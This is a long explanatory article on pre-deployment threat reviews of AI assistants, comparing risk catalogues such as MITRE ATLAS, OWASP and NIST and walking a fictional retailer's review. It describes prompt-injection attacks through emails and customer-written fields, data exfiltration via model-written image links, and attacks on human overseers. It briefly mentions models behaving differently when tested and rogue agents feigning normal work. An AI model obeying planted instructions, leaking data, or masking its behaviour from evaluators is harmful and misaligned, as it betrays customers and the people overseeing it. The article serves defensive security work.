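# Threat review of AI systems before production deployment, and the published risk catalogues it is based on

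## What a threat review is and when it catches a failure

A threat review is a structured examination, before launch, of what could go wrong with a particular AI system and what to do about it. It produces a threat model, a document that sets out the system's parts, the threats to them, how those threats rank and the measures the team has chosen. Reviewers usually start from an outside body's catalogue of risks, attacks or failure types, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications or MITRE ATLAS, and check whether each entry applies to the system.

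Suppose a retailer wants to put an assistant on its website on Monday. The assistant answers questions about products and orders, and reads customers' emails so it can refer to them. On Friday, somebody has to decide whether to launch it as it is, launch it without the email feature, or wait.

The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), which has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and any emails the software has fetched as one stretch of text. If the retailer also gives the model tools, for instance to issue refunds, the assistant becomes an agent, a system that chooses and carries out steps itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes working with "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The retailer should worry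 about this lack of oversight, because an agent's mistakes can lose money as well as cause embarrassment.

Putting everything into one stretch of text also makes prompt injection possible, in which text from a user or a document makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend. For example, the model may obey an order addressed to it in an email. A commentary in Infosecurity Magazine compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data. LLMs are meant to follow natural language, so the commentary's author doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection and concludes that developers can offer only statistical assurances about it.

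### Six terms, one assistant

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, such as its files. At the retailer, one threat is that the assistant shows a customer somebody else's order, whether because of a thief or a bug. Unlike this definition, most of the definitions under *threat* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) count harm to individuals as well as to the organisation, and require the harm to come through events such as unauthorised access, disclosure or modification of information.

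A vulnerability is the weakness that lets the threat happen. In the retailer's system, the vulnerability is that emails from strangers and instructions from the developer reach the model as the same kind of text. Bengio and colleagues count only weaknesses that a malicious actor could exploit, while several definitions in NIST's entry for *vulnerability* also cover weaknesses that someone triggers by accident. The wider definition suits AI systems better, because an innocent customer who forwards a long chain of old emails can also confuse the assistant.

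Some failures involve no break-in. The assistant might promise free returns for ninety days when the retailer allows thirty, even though nobody has gained unauthorized access or changed a file. Safety engineers would call this a hazard, which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. The hazard here can be written as "The assistant states terms the retailer does not offer." It should not be written as "The model makes things up," which names a cause inside one component. Leveson and Thomas want hazards stated without causes so that analysts do not overlook less obvious causes. One of their examples is controlled flight into terrain, which an analyst who looks only for technical breakdowns may leave out.

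A failure is harm or unintended behaviour in a real system, whether or not an attacker caused it. The leaked order and the ninety-day promise become failures once they happen to a customer. A failure recorded in a public database or report is also an incident.

A control is a measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful, though writers on AI safety often use the word for the ability to steer or halt a system. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested two controls on a chatbot much like the retailer's, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customer emails. The chatbot ran in a sandbox with no real user data. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and without the controls about 80% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email with planted instructions led the model to announce that it had given the sender administrator rights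 and to print a list of user accounts. They then stripped the markup from retrieved documents and wrapped each email in tags that marked it as an email, and the success rate fell to about 15%. The percentages look rounded (85% in one category would mean 25.5 successes in 30 trials) and come from one small model, so the size of the drop deserves more weight than the exact figures.

NIST defines residual risk as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". A named person has to accept it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score a risk as likelihood times impact, each from 1 to 5. Their controls lowered likelihood from 4 to 2 and left impact at 5, so the score fell from 20 (critical on their scale) to 10 (medium).

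Whoever signs on Friday should know that the 15% chance of success behind the medium rating is for one attempt, and an attacker can send more than one email. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, the same as for a single attempt before the controls. Attempts on the same model are not really independent, so the true figure is probably lower.

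### Four questions and six categories

Security engineers worked out most of this on ordinary software, under the name threat modelling. The fifteen practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduce the practice to four questions, which the retailer's team might answer like this:

- What are we working on? An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can look up orders.
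- What can go wrong? An email can instruct it to reveal somebody else's order.
- What are we going to do about it? Tag the emails, and limit each lookup to the customer who has logged in.
- Did we do a good enough job? Nobody knows yet.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces the wording to work between 2006 and 2014 and defends it in detail. Asking "What are we building?" would invite a team to reopen everything it has already finished, whereas "working on" limits the review to parts that people can still change easily. That is sensible, but Shostack concedes in a footnote that some threats appear only when someone looks at the parts together. For example, the retailer's team may be working only on the email feature, while the danger lies in what the email can do to a refund tool from last year.

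Shostack lists four possible answers to the third question: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. Tagging the emails mitigates the risk, dropping the email feature eliminates it, signing off on the remaining risk accepts it, and an insurance policy would transfer some of the cost.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, follows the same sequence in four steps and applies it to the people who oversee an AI system. It argues that attackers can target the oversight itself, by bribing or coercing the overseer or by tampering with what the overseer sees. So if the retailer adds an employee who approves refunds, that employee belongs in the diagram too, because a new control can bring new threats.

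Many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, to work out what can go wrong. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it to Microsoft's product teams in an internal journal in April 1999, and according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, their paper stayed out of public view for more than a decade. Microsoft later made threat modelling part of its standard development process. *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the technique used there as "STRIDE per element". Reviewers draw how data flows through the system, then ask which of the six threats could affect each element. They look hardest at trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. For example, a customer's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the text that the model reads.

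| Category | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Someone writes in another customer's name and asks about "my" order |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An intruder edits the product pages the assistant answers from |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A customer denies asking for a new delivery address, and the retailer kept no log |
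| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | The assistant quotes one customer's email to another |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | A script sends thousands of very long questions |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A planted instruction gets the assistant to use a tool meant for staff |

Prompt injection has no row of its own. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reasonably file it under elevation of privilege, but a planted instruction could also lead the assistant to disclose information or change an order. The invented returns policy does not fit well in any row, because STRIDE lists ways a system can lose a security property, and an assistant that makes a mistake without anyone tampering with it has not lost one. Such gaps are much of the reason catalogues have been written specifically for AI.

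### How a review differs from testing

People use "threat review", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" loosely, and an organisation that has done one may believe it has done the others. Each starts from different material, which limits what it can establish.

A threat review starts from a diagram, some documents and a few people who know the system. It can therefore take place before anyone has written code, and it can expose a bad arrangement of parts while the design is still easy to change. But reviewers cannot learn from a diagram how often an attack will work. If the diagram omits a connection, the threat model will probably omit the threats to it.

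Model evaluation runs a predetermined set of tests on a finished model and produces a score that people can compare across models and versions. Bengio and colleagues caution that test conditions differ from real use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Gaikwad (2026) adds in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark shows how thoroughly someone searched a given set of harms, but not whether it was the right set.

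Gaikwad illustrates the point with a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (about 9%) when the requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013, which is too low because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages. Another model graded the answers, and no native speaker checked the grades. Even so, a developer who tested only in English would have seen no unsafe answers.

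Red teaming needs a running system and people or programs to attack it. One successful attack proves that the attack is possible, which discussing a diagram cannot do. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low, and that results vary with the team's members, instructions and number of rounds. The sandbox chatbot shows how review and red teaming complement each other. The threat model identified emails as a likely way in, and red teaming then showed how often attacks by email worked.

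An impact assessment begins with the planned use and the people it affects. The retailer could use it to learn that a wrong answer about returns most hurts customers who cannot afford to lose the money, and roughly how many of them there are. The assessment would not reveal the weakness in how the software handles emails.

### Five conditions for catching a failure

Shostack recalls that "Did we do a good job?" was at first a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats, and later whether it had filed tickets and fixed the problems. A team can pass that check and still suffer a failure it never thought of. A stricter test is whether the review stopped a failure that would have happened without it. A review that relies on a catalogue alone can pass this test only if five conditions hold.

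A threat review can catch a failure only if the failure is listed, meaning that some entry in the catalogue covers it. Whether an entry covers a failure depends on how broadly people read it. An entry called "harmful output" covers nearly everything but helps a reviewer notice very little, so broad entries can increase a catalogue's coverage while making it less useful to reviewers.

The reviewers must find the threat in their own system and write down that a stranger's email can make this assistant reveal an order. Knowing that prompt injection exists is not enough. They must also rank the threat high enough for it to be considered for fixing before Monday.

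Someone must then act on what the review finds. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says threat modelling is incomplete until the team has created work items for its findings. Shostack also wants findings tracked, but would leave fixing them out of the definition of threat modelling, because including it makes threat modelling look slow and expensive. Under either definition, a team can finish its threat model without fixing the problems it found. The team may be right to knowingly accept a risk, but if the failure then happens, the review did not catch it.

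Finally, the review must still match the system in production. If the retailer replaces the model in March or adds a refund tool in April, Friday's review no longer describes the deployed assistant.

Reviewers can also think of failures that are on no list. Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. It also asks teams to question their own assumptions, for instance that every logged-in user means well. The Manifesto values finding design issues over "checkbox compliance". Gaikwad gives the historical example of cryptography, where specialists spent years testing the mathematics of banking systems. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines in 1993, almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedure. People with other backgrounds later added whole classes of attack, such as recovering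 a key from the time a computation takes.

Gaikwad concludes that searching harder inside a fixed list will not reveal a missing entry, and that people from outside the developers' own setting are likely to supply it. This seems right for automated attacks that work through known categories of harm, but Gaikwad did not test the different approach of openly asking an AI system what a list leaves out.

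With both routes, the probability that a review catches a failure is as follows, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(caught) = [P(listed) × P(found | listed) + P(unlisted) × P(found | unlisted)] × P(prioritised | found) × P(acted on | prioritised) × P(still valid | acted on)

Consider an example with made-up numbers. Suppose the catalogue lists 70% of the failures that would otherwise occur, and reviewers find 80% of the listed failures and 30% of the unlisted ones. They then find 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, or 65% of all the failures. If the team prioritises 80% of what it finds and acts on 80% of that, and the review still fits the running system in 90% of those cases, the review catches 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 37% of the failures. More than six in ten still get through, although none of the assumptions looks bad apart from the 30% for unlisted failures.

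Changing one number at a time, while holding the rest fixed, shows where more effort would help. A catalogue that listed every failure would raise the result to 0.46. Acting on every prioritised finding would raise it to 0.47, and doubling the reviewers' success with unlisted threats, from 30% to 60%, would raise it to 0.43. On these made-up figures, a retailer with one spare week would gain about as much from closing its open tickets as from waiting for a complete catalogue.

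Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the formula does not assume that the conditions are independent. It does require all the factors to describe the same failures in the same kind of system, which real measurements seldom do. If one person estimates coverage from public incidents and another measures detection in a classroom exercise, the product of the two would not describe any particular system.

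## The published catalogues: what they list and how they are made

The retailer's team must choose a catalogue before checking its assistant against one, and the popular catalogues do not all list the same kind of thing. MITRE ATLAS lists what attackers do. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications mostly lists weaknesses in software. Others list harms to people, or ways a system can go wrong when nobody is attacking it. A failure can therefore have its own entry in one catalogue and none in another.

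### What the makers count

A catalogue of attacker techniques will have an entry for the email that caused the order leak, because planting instructions in an email is something an attacker does. It will have no entry for the ninety-day returns promise, which involved no attacker. A technique entry also doesn't show whether this particular assistant is vulnerable, so the team has to work that out from its own diagram.

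A catalogue of application weaknesses focuses on the software rather than the attacker. A team using one would check whether the assistant can open orders that belong to someone other than the logged-in customer. Developers tend to like such lists because they can fix the weaknesses listed. But Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, note that OWASP's list offers limited insight into what attackers can do and how their methods work. A team that knows only its weaknesses may rate each one as minor and miss an attack that combines several of them.

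Catalogues of harms classify failures by their effect on the customer, who has lost some privacy in one case and perhaps the price of a coat in the other. They cover both failures, whether or not an attacker is involved. The drawback is that an entry such as "data privacy" does not show the team that the problem will arrive by email.

Catalogues of failure modes come from reliability engineering and list ways a system can do the wrong thing, such as misreading an instruction or inventing a fact. The returns promise is one such failure. Engineers can estimate how often these failures happen by watching ordinary traffic. That method doesn't work against an adversary, who will keep rewording an email until it works and then send that version to everyone.

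Most catalogues mix these units a little, but Cisco's mixes them a lot. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) arranges 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques in one hierarchy, together with 25 categories of harmful content. Combining them is a reasonable aim, but it puts some entries in odd places. "Hallucinations / Misinformation" is listed as a subtechnique under an objective, which the framework defines as a high-level attacker goal. A reviewer who applies that definition strictly might mark the entry as not applicable because no attacker caused the invented returns policy.

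### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, launched ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in 2021. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and kept the same layout. Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance or exfiltration (getting data out). The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques.

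Each ATLAS case study traces a single attack through the matrix. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) cites one in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are controls linked to the techniques they address.

The catalogue has grown quickly. The September 2025 counts come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the November counts come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. For mid-2026, the counts of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques come from Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, and the other two figures come from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. The latter is undated, but its total of 178 techniques equals Expel's techniques and sub-techniques combined.

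| | September 2025 (v5.0.0) | November 2025 (v5.1.0) | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 84 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 56 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 32 | 37 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 | 68 |

The number of techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS grew from 112 to 178 in less than a year. Much of the growth is MITRE catching up on attacks that involve AI agents; attackers probably did not invent 66 new methods in that time. A team that checked every entry in September 2025 has looked at no more than 63% of the current list, so a threat model that cites "ATLAS" without a version number is hard to interpret.

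Anyone can propose an ATLAS entry, and MITRE decides which to include. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes a new release every month. It has also begun issuing rapid response reports after major incidents to give defenders some guidance sooner.

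### Does ATLAS lag behind attackers?

Chang and colleagues complain that ATLAS "relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios". If that is right, a review that starts from ATLAS will be weakest on the newest parts of the system.

In September 2025, when companies were already running AI agents, MITRE added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques to its catalogue. Nearly all of them concern agents, including one for planting false content in an agent's memory. The same release renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Before that, a reviewer looking for attacks on an agent's tools had to know to search for plugins.

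But "documented" is a lower bar than it sounds. Since September 2025 each technique has carried one of three maturity labels:

- Feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

A laboratory result is therefore enough. ATT&CK is much stricter, and MITRE tells would-be contributors that it adds only techniques "observed in real operations".

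Kiribuchi and colleagues list several attacks missing from ATLAS in mid-2025, including property inference, in which an attacker works out facts about the training data as a whole; adversarial fine-tuning, or further training with hostile intent; and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. All of these come from published research, which would have met ATLAS's low bar for evidence, so they are probably missing because the editors lacked time or considered them out of scope.

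The rule is useful mainly because it saves readers time. People can imagine far more attacks than any team has time to check, and requiring that somebody has actually carried out the attack removes most of them. A case study is also more likely than an imagined scenario to convince a developer who doubts that an email can hijack the assistant. The maturity labels ease the trade-off further, because the ATLAS website lets users filter by them. A small retailer could reasonably begin with the realized techniques, while a bank might want the feasible ones too.

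Monthly releases shorten the delay between an attack method's publication and its entry in the catalogue, but not the delay before publication, since attackers have good reason to keep new methods secret. A team reviewing an unfamiliar kind of system therefore needs an open-ended prompt such as STRIDE as well as ATLAS. Chang and colleagues' remedy is Cisco's own framework, the only one with "yes" marks throughout their comparison table. The table marks ATLAS "no" on agents and tools, although MITRE had added material on them three months earlier. They also write that ATLAS does not prescribe controls, which is true only in the sense that the mitigations it lists are optional.

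### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten worst risks in web applications. It released its first list for LLMs in 2023. OWASP (2026) dates the third edition to August 3, 2026 and credits hundreds of experts. Each entry has an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
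|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Planted instructions, now including those hidden in images, audio or stored memory |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The model reveals private data or secrets |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Someone tampers with a third-party model, dataset or other component |
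| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted data or fine-tuning changes how the model behaves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Cheap requests set off expensive computation |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A fluent wrong answer leads to a bad decision or action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | An outsider extracts instructions, tool descriptions or policy text not meant for users |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the database the assistant searches let someone plant results or learn about other people's documents |
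| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software trusts the model's output too much |

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP kept all ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one. "System prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure", because the developer's standing instructions are only part of what the model receives and the user does not see. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a security vendor, also lists tool descriptions and policy text fetched from company files as hidden context. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of it. The retailer should therefore keep passwords out of the assistant's instructions, which is easier than keeping the instructions secret.

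Invicti says excessive agency rose the most, but by its own figures unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth. For a team that read every entry last year, the changes in scope matter more than the new order. Improper output handling fell furthest and is now outside the top five, so a team that reads only those five will miss that OWASP widened it to include programs that automatically load an image or page named in the model's output. An attacker can use this to steal data by getting the model to write a web address that contains it.

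The list covers the invented returns policy, which fits poorly into STRIDE, under Misinformation. Misinformation needs no attacker, and it is an outlier among entries that mostly describe security weaknesses. The 2026 edition also covers wrong answers that trigger actions. If the assistant only promises a ninety-day return window, the customer may be annoyed when a return is refused on day thirty-one, but an assistant with a refund tool would issue the refund.

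A risk can be listed without a documented case. Practitioners' votes count for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. I think many readers would agree that the list's fixed length is more restrictive than these rules.

 

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorts incidents into a taxonomy of 20 entries. A list of ten has to leave out half of them, and the omitted entries get no page, scenarios or mitigations.

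### Components, actors and the agentic list

Unlike earlier editions, the 2026 edition distinguishes between a model that is a component inside an application, which the LLM list covers, and a model that is an actor, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. For actors, OWASP wants teams to use its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as well.

OWASP (2025) released that list in December 2025 after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. A review board evaluated the list, with members from organizations including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. In the hypothetical examples below, the retailer has given its assistant a refund tool and connected it to other agents.

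| | Entry | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | An email turns the agent from answering a complaint to exporting orders |
| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its refund tool to pay a refund nobody is owed |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses a manager's access rights to serve a customer |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool from another company contains planted instructions |
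| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program that arrived as an attachment |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | A false note that a customer is exempt from checks stays in memory for months |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | The warehouse agent accepts a forged message from "the refund agent" |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One wrong stock figure leads several agents to cancel thousands of orders |
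| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a payment because the agent's explanation sounds confident |
| 10 | Rogue agents | An agent pursues something other than its task while appearing to work normally |

Entry names vary a little between documents. OWASP's announcement uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking" for what Chang and colleagues, and most other writers, call goal hijack. A search of old threat models may miss the entry unless it includes both names.

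Whether a model counts as a component or an actor depends on the system's design, so the same model can be either. The retailer's assistant is already close to being an actor on launch day, because looking up an order is a tool call, even if a harmless-looking one. The refund tool in April would clearly make it an actor. Respan, another vendor, observes that many real incidents are borderline and that OWASP advises reading both lists. The LLM list includes excessive agency, although that risk mainly concerns systems that can act. OWASP handles the overlap with cross-references from that entry and from the one on unbounded consumption.

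The distinction is most useful when someone proposes adding a tool or persistent memory, which should prompt the team to check whether the agentic list now applies.

### NIST, MIT and Microsoft

NIST publishes two quite different catalogues. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, or NIST AI 100-2e2025, is a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that draws on more than 400 references. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, NIST first separates predictive systems, such as a fraud detector, from generative ones, such as a chatbot. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information, misuse it, or compromise its supply chain.

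One attack can serve several of those aims, so it can be listed several times. Model poisoning, for example, has three identifiers. Kiribuchi and colleagues say that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks with different objectives, and they find the repetition an obstacle for practitioners. It would bother a retailer working down the list more than a hospital whose priority is keeping a system available, since the hospital can go straight to that branch.

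NIST AI 600-1, the *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, starts from harms. Its twelve risks include data privacy, harmful bias, environmental impacts, help with chemical or nuclear weapons, and confabulation, NIST's term for false content presented confidently. Each comes with suggested actions, over 200 in all. "Information security" is one of the twelve, and most of ATLAS would fit inside it. The profile helps reviewers notice when they have ignored whole areas, such as bias, but it is a poor tool for finding the particular email that will cause trouble.

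The MIT AI Risk Repository collects every risk that researchers at MIT found in published frameworks and sorts them by cause and by subject. The first version, in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 frameworks, and later versions more than doubled the number of risks. The repository classifies causes by whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether intentionally or not, and whether before or after deployment. A reviewer can use these categories to find the unintentional harms that ATLAS leaves out. But the repository omits any risk that no published framework lists, and it has too many entries for anyone to check them all against one shopping assistant.

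Microsoft's AI Red Team published its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. It divides failures into security and safety, and also into those new with agents and existing ones that now matter more. The safety half contains entries that an attack catalogue would miss, such as an agent that misinterprets its instructions. The security half overlaps heavily with OWASP's agentic list. One of the taxonomy's worked examples is an email assistant that stores an attacker's instruction in memory and later forwards internal messages.

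| Catalogue | Who decides what enters | Documented case needed? | Revision | Names controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, from public submissions | Yes, though research is enough | Monthly | Yes |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | OWASP contributors, largely by vote | No | Editions for 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | OWASP contributors, with an expert review board | No | First edition December 2025 | Yes |
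| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST and outside co-authors | Published research | January 2024, March 2025 | Yes |
| NIST AI 600-1 | NIST, after public comment | No | July 2024 | Yes, as suggested actions |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | MIT researchers | No, but a published framework must name the risk | Occasional updates | Not in the risk entries |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Microsoft's AI Red Team | No | April 2025 | Yes |

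These publishers are less independent than they appear in the table. Zenity, which sells security for agents, helped MITRE with the agent techniques of September 2025, and its co-founder Michael Bargury endorses the new LLM list in an announcement by OWASP (2026). Microsoft took part in MITRE's project, and NIST staff sat on OWASP's review board. This overlap is natural in a young field and probably improves the entries, but the retailer should not count five catalogues that all name prompt injection as five separate opinions.

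### Translating between catalogues

A company may have to report in NIST's terms while its engineers work from OWASP's list and its security staff think in ATLAS techniques. For such readers OWASP added an appendix to the 2026 edition that maps all ten entries to nine other frameworks. Invicti lists them, and they are a mixed group:

- ATLAS and ATT&CK describe attacks.
- CWE, also from MITRE, lists weaknesses in software generally.
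- OWASP's Agentic Top 10 and its GenAI Data Security guidance cover neighbouring risks.
- NIST AI 600-1 and the broader NIST AI Risk Management Framework concern how an organisation manages risk.
- The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a list of controls.
- OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System rates severity.

A link from prompt injection to ATLAS shows roughly how attackers carry it out, while a link to the Controls Matrix points to measures that may help. Neither link makes the two entries equivalent, and the fit can be loose. In Kiribuchi and colleagues' tables, the single category of prompt injection corresponds to six NIST entries and four in ATLAS, so a compliance report could mark all ten as covered after one test.

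In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined OWASP and MITRE entries with others into 55 threats and compared these with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They acknowledge that the number 55 partly reflects how finely the catalogues divide threats, and that direct and indirect prompt injection almost always occur together for insurance purposes. They kept the fine divisions because two threats that look alike to an engineer can fall under different policies.

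OWASP's appendix names the exact version of each framework it maps to, so its references keep their meaning when a framework is updated. But ATLAS changes every month, so the mapping goes out of date. Leung and colleagues describe their catalogues as current to May 2026 but cite ATLAS v5.1.0 from the previous November, even though Vectra AI mentions a v5.4.0 from February. A retailer that relies on a mapping should use it to find the right part of ATLAS and then read the current version.

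### One hostile email under four labels

Suppose a stranger sends the retailer an email with instructions hidden in it. The assistant reads the email, opens a file of customer addresses and sends the contents to the stranger. The four kinds of catalogue would classify this event differently.

| Catalogue | Likely entries | What the reviewer then looks for |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM prompt injection; data from AI services; exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Points along the attack where the retailer could block it or record it |
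| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency | Whether the assistant needs access to the file, or a tool for sending |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Data privacy; information security | Whose addresses the file contains, and what could happen to those people |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Cross-domain prompt injection; incorrect permissions | Whether the design separates strangers' text from instructions, and whether the same leak could happen by accident |

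The labels lead to different defences. A team that writes "prompt injection" will probably work on the emails, for instance by tagging them, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did. A team that writes "excessive agency" is more likely to remove the assistant's sending tool. The assistant would then follow instructions in hostile emails as often as before, but it could no longer send the file to anyone.

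Even that may not stop the customers' details from leaking. If the employee's mail program loads images automatically, the assistant can write an image address that contains the details, and the program will send them to the attacker's server. This falls under improper output handling, the tenth entry. The victim doesn't have to click on anything. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a "zero-click" flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a case of indirect prompt injection.

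Leung and colleagues also use an idea that applies across all these labels, the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". A system is open to this sort of theft when it combines private data, content from untrusted people, and a way to communicate with the outside. Each part can look harmless when listed separately. The retailer's assistant has all three almost by definition, since its job is to read customers' emails and reply with details of their orders. The private data is probably the easiest part to reduce. If the software lets the assistant open only the records of the customer it is serving, it cannot open the file of addresses, however persuasive the email.

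## One review worked through from system diagram to sign-off

The review below covers the retailer's assistant as planned for April, with the refund tool added. The agent reads emails sent to the support address, looks up orders and answers questions from the company's help pages. It also issues refunds without human approval, up to $200 each and at most 50 a day. The retailer and its figures are fictional.

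### Scope and data flows

The team first writes down what it will examine: the agent's program, the model, the tools, the support inbox and the refund requests that the retailer sends to the payment processor. It leaves out the website's checkout and the processor itself because other people review them.

The team also lists its assumptions, including that a refund can go only to the card used to pay for the order. A developer checks the code and finds that the refund tool can also send a gift card to any email address. Somebody had added the option for a Christmas promotion, and nobody at the review remembered it.

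The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for partly automating such reviews, notes that the various styles of diagram share four kinds of item: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. The retailer's external entities are the people who write emails, the support staff and the payment processor. Its processes are the agent's program, the model and the refund service. Its data stores are the order database, the help pages and the log.

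The program and the model need separate boxes on the system diagram. The model only produces text, including text that requests a refund, and the program decides whether to carry out the request. A team that draws one box labelled "AI assistant" has nowhere to show a check between the model and the program.

These flows cross a trust boundary:

| Flow | What passes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
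| Sender to model | Email text | Anyone can write to the support address |
| Help pages to model | Passages from the pages | Staff and an outside agency can edit them |
| Order database to model | Order records | The records include delivery notes that customers typed |
| Model to refund service | Order number and amount | Text from the model turns into money |
| Program to sender | The reply | It leaves the company |
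| Program to staff console | Replies and a log of tool calls | Staff software displays text that the model wrote |

The delivery notes are the easiest source of untrusted text to overlook. In *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, Stevens (2026) reviews a similar agent that reads customers' tickets, queries company data and emails replies. Stevens marks customer-written database fields as a source of untrusted text. At the retailer, a filter on incoming emails would not catch an instruction that somebody typed into the "leave with a neighbour" box three weeks earlier.

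Stevens also observes that each tool usually has an owner and an access review, but often nobody owns the chain between the tools. At the retailer, the order lookup and the reply together would let a stranger write in about order 48213 and receive somebody's home address.

The diagram also shows a flaw in an earlier plan. The team had meant to limit each lookup to the logged-in customer, but customers don't log in to send an email. The program can identify the customer only by the sender's address, which is easy to forge.

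### STRIDE on each element

The diagram has nine elements apart from the flows, so the six STRIDE categories give at least 54 combinations to consider. Most are dull and the team crosses them out quickly. (Nobody worries much about the payment processor denying that it received a refund request.) These remain:

| Element | What could go wrong | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Email sender | Somebody forges a customer's address | Spoofing |
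| Email sender | A customer denies having asked for a refund | Repudiation |
| Help pages | Somebody uses the agency's login to rewrite the returns policy | Tampering |
| Order database | The agent fetches another customer's order | Information disclosure |
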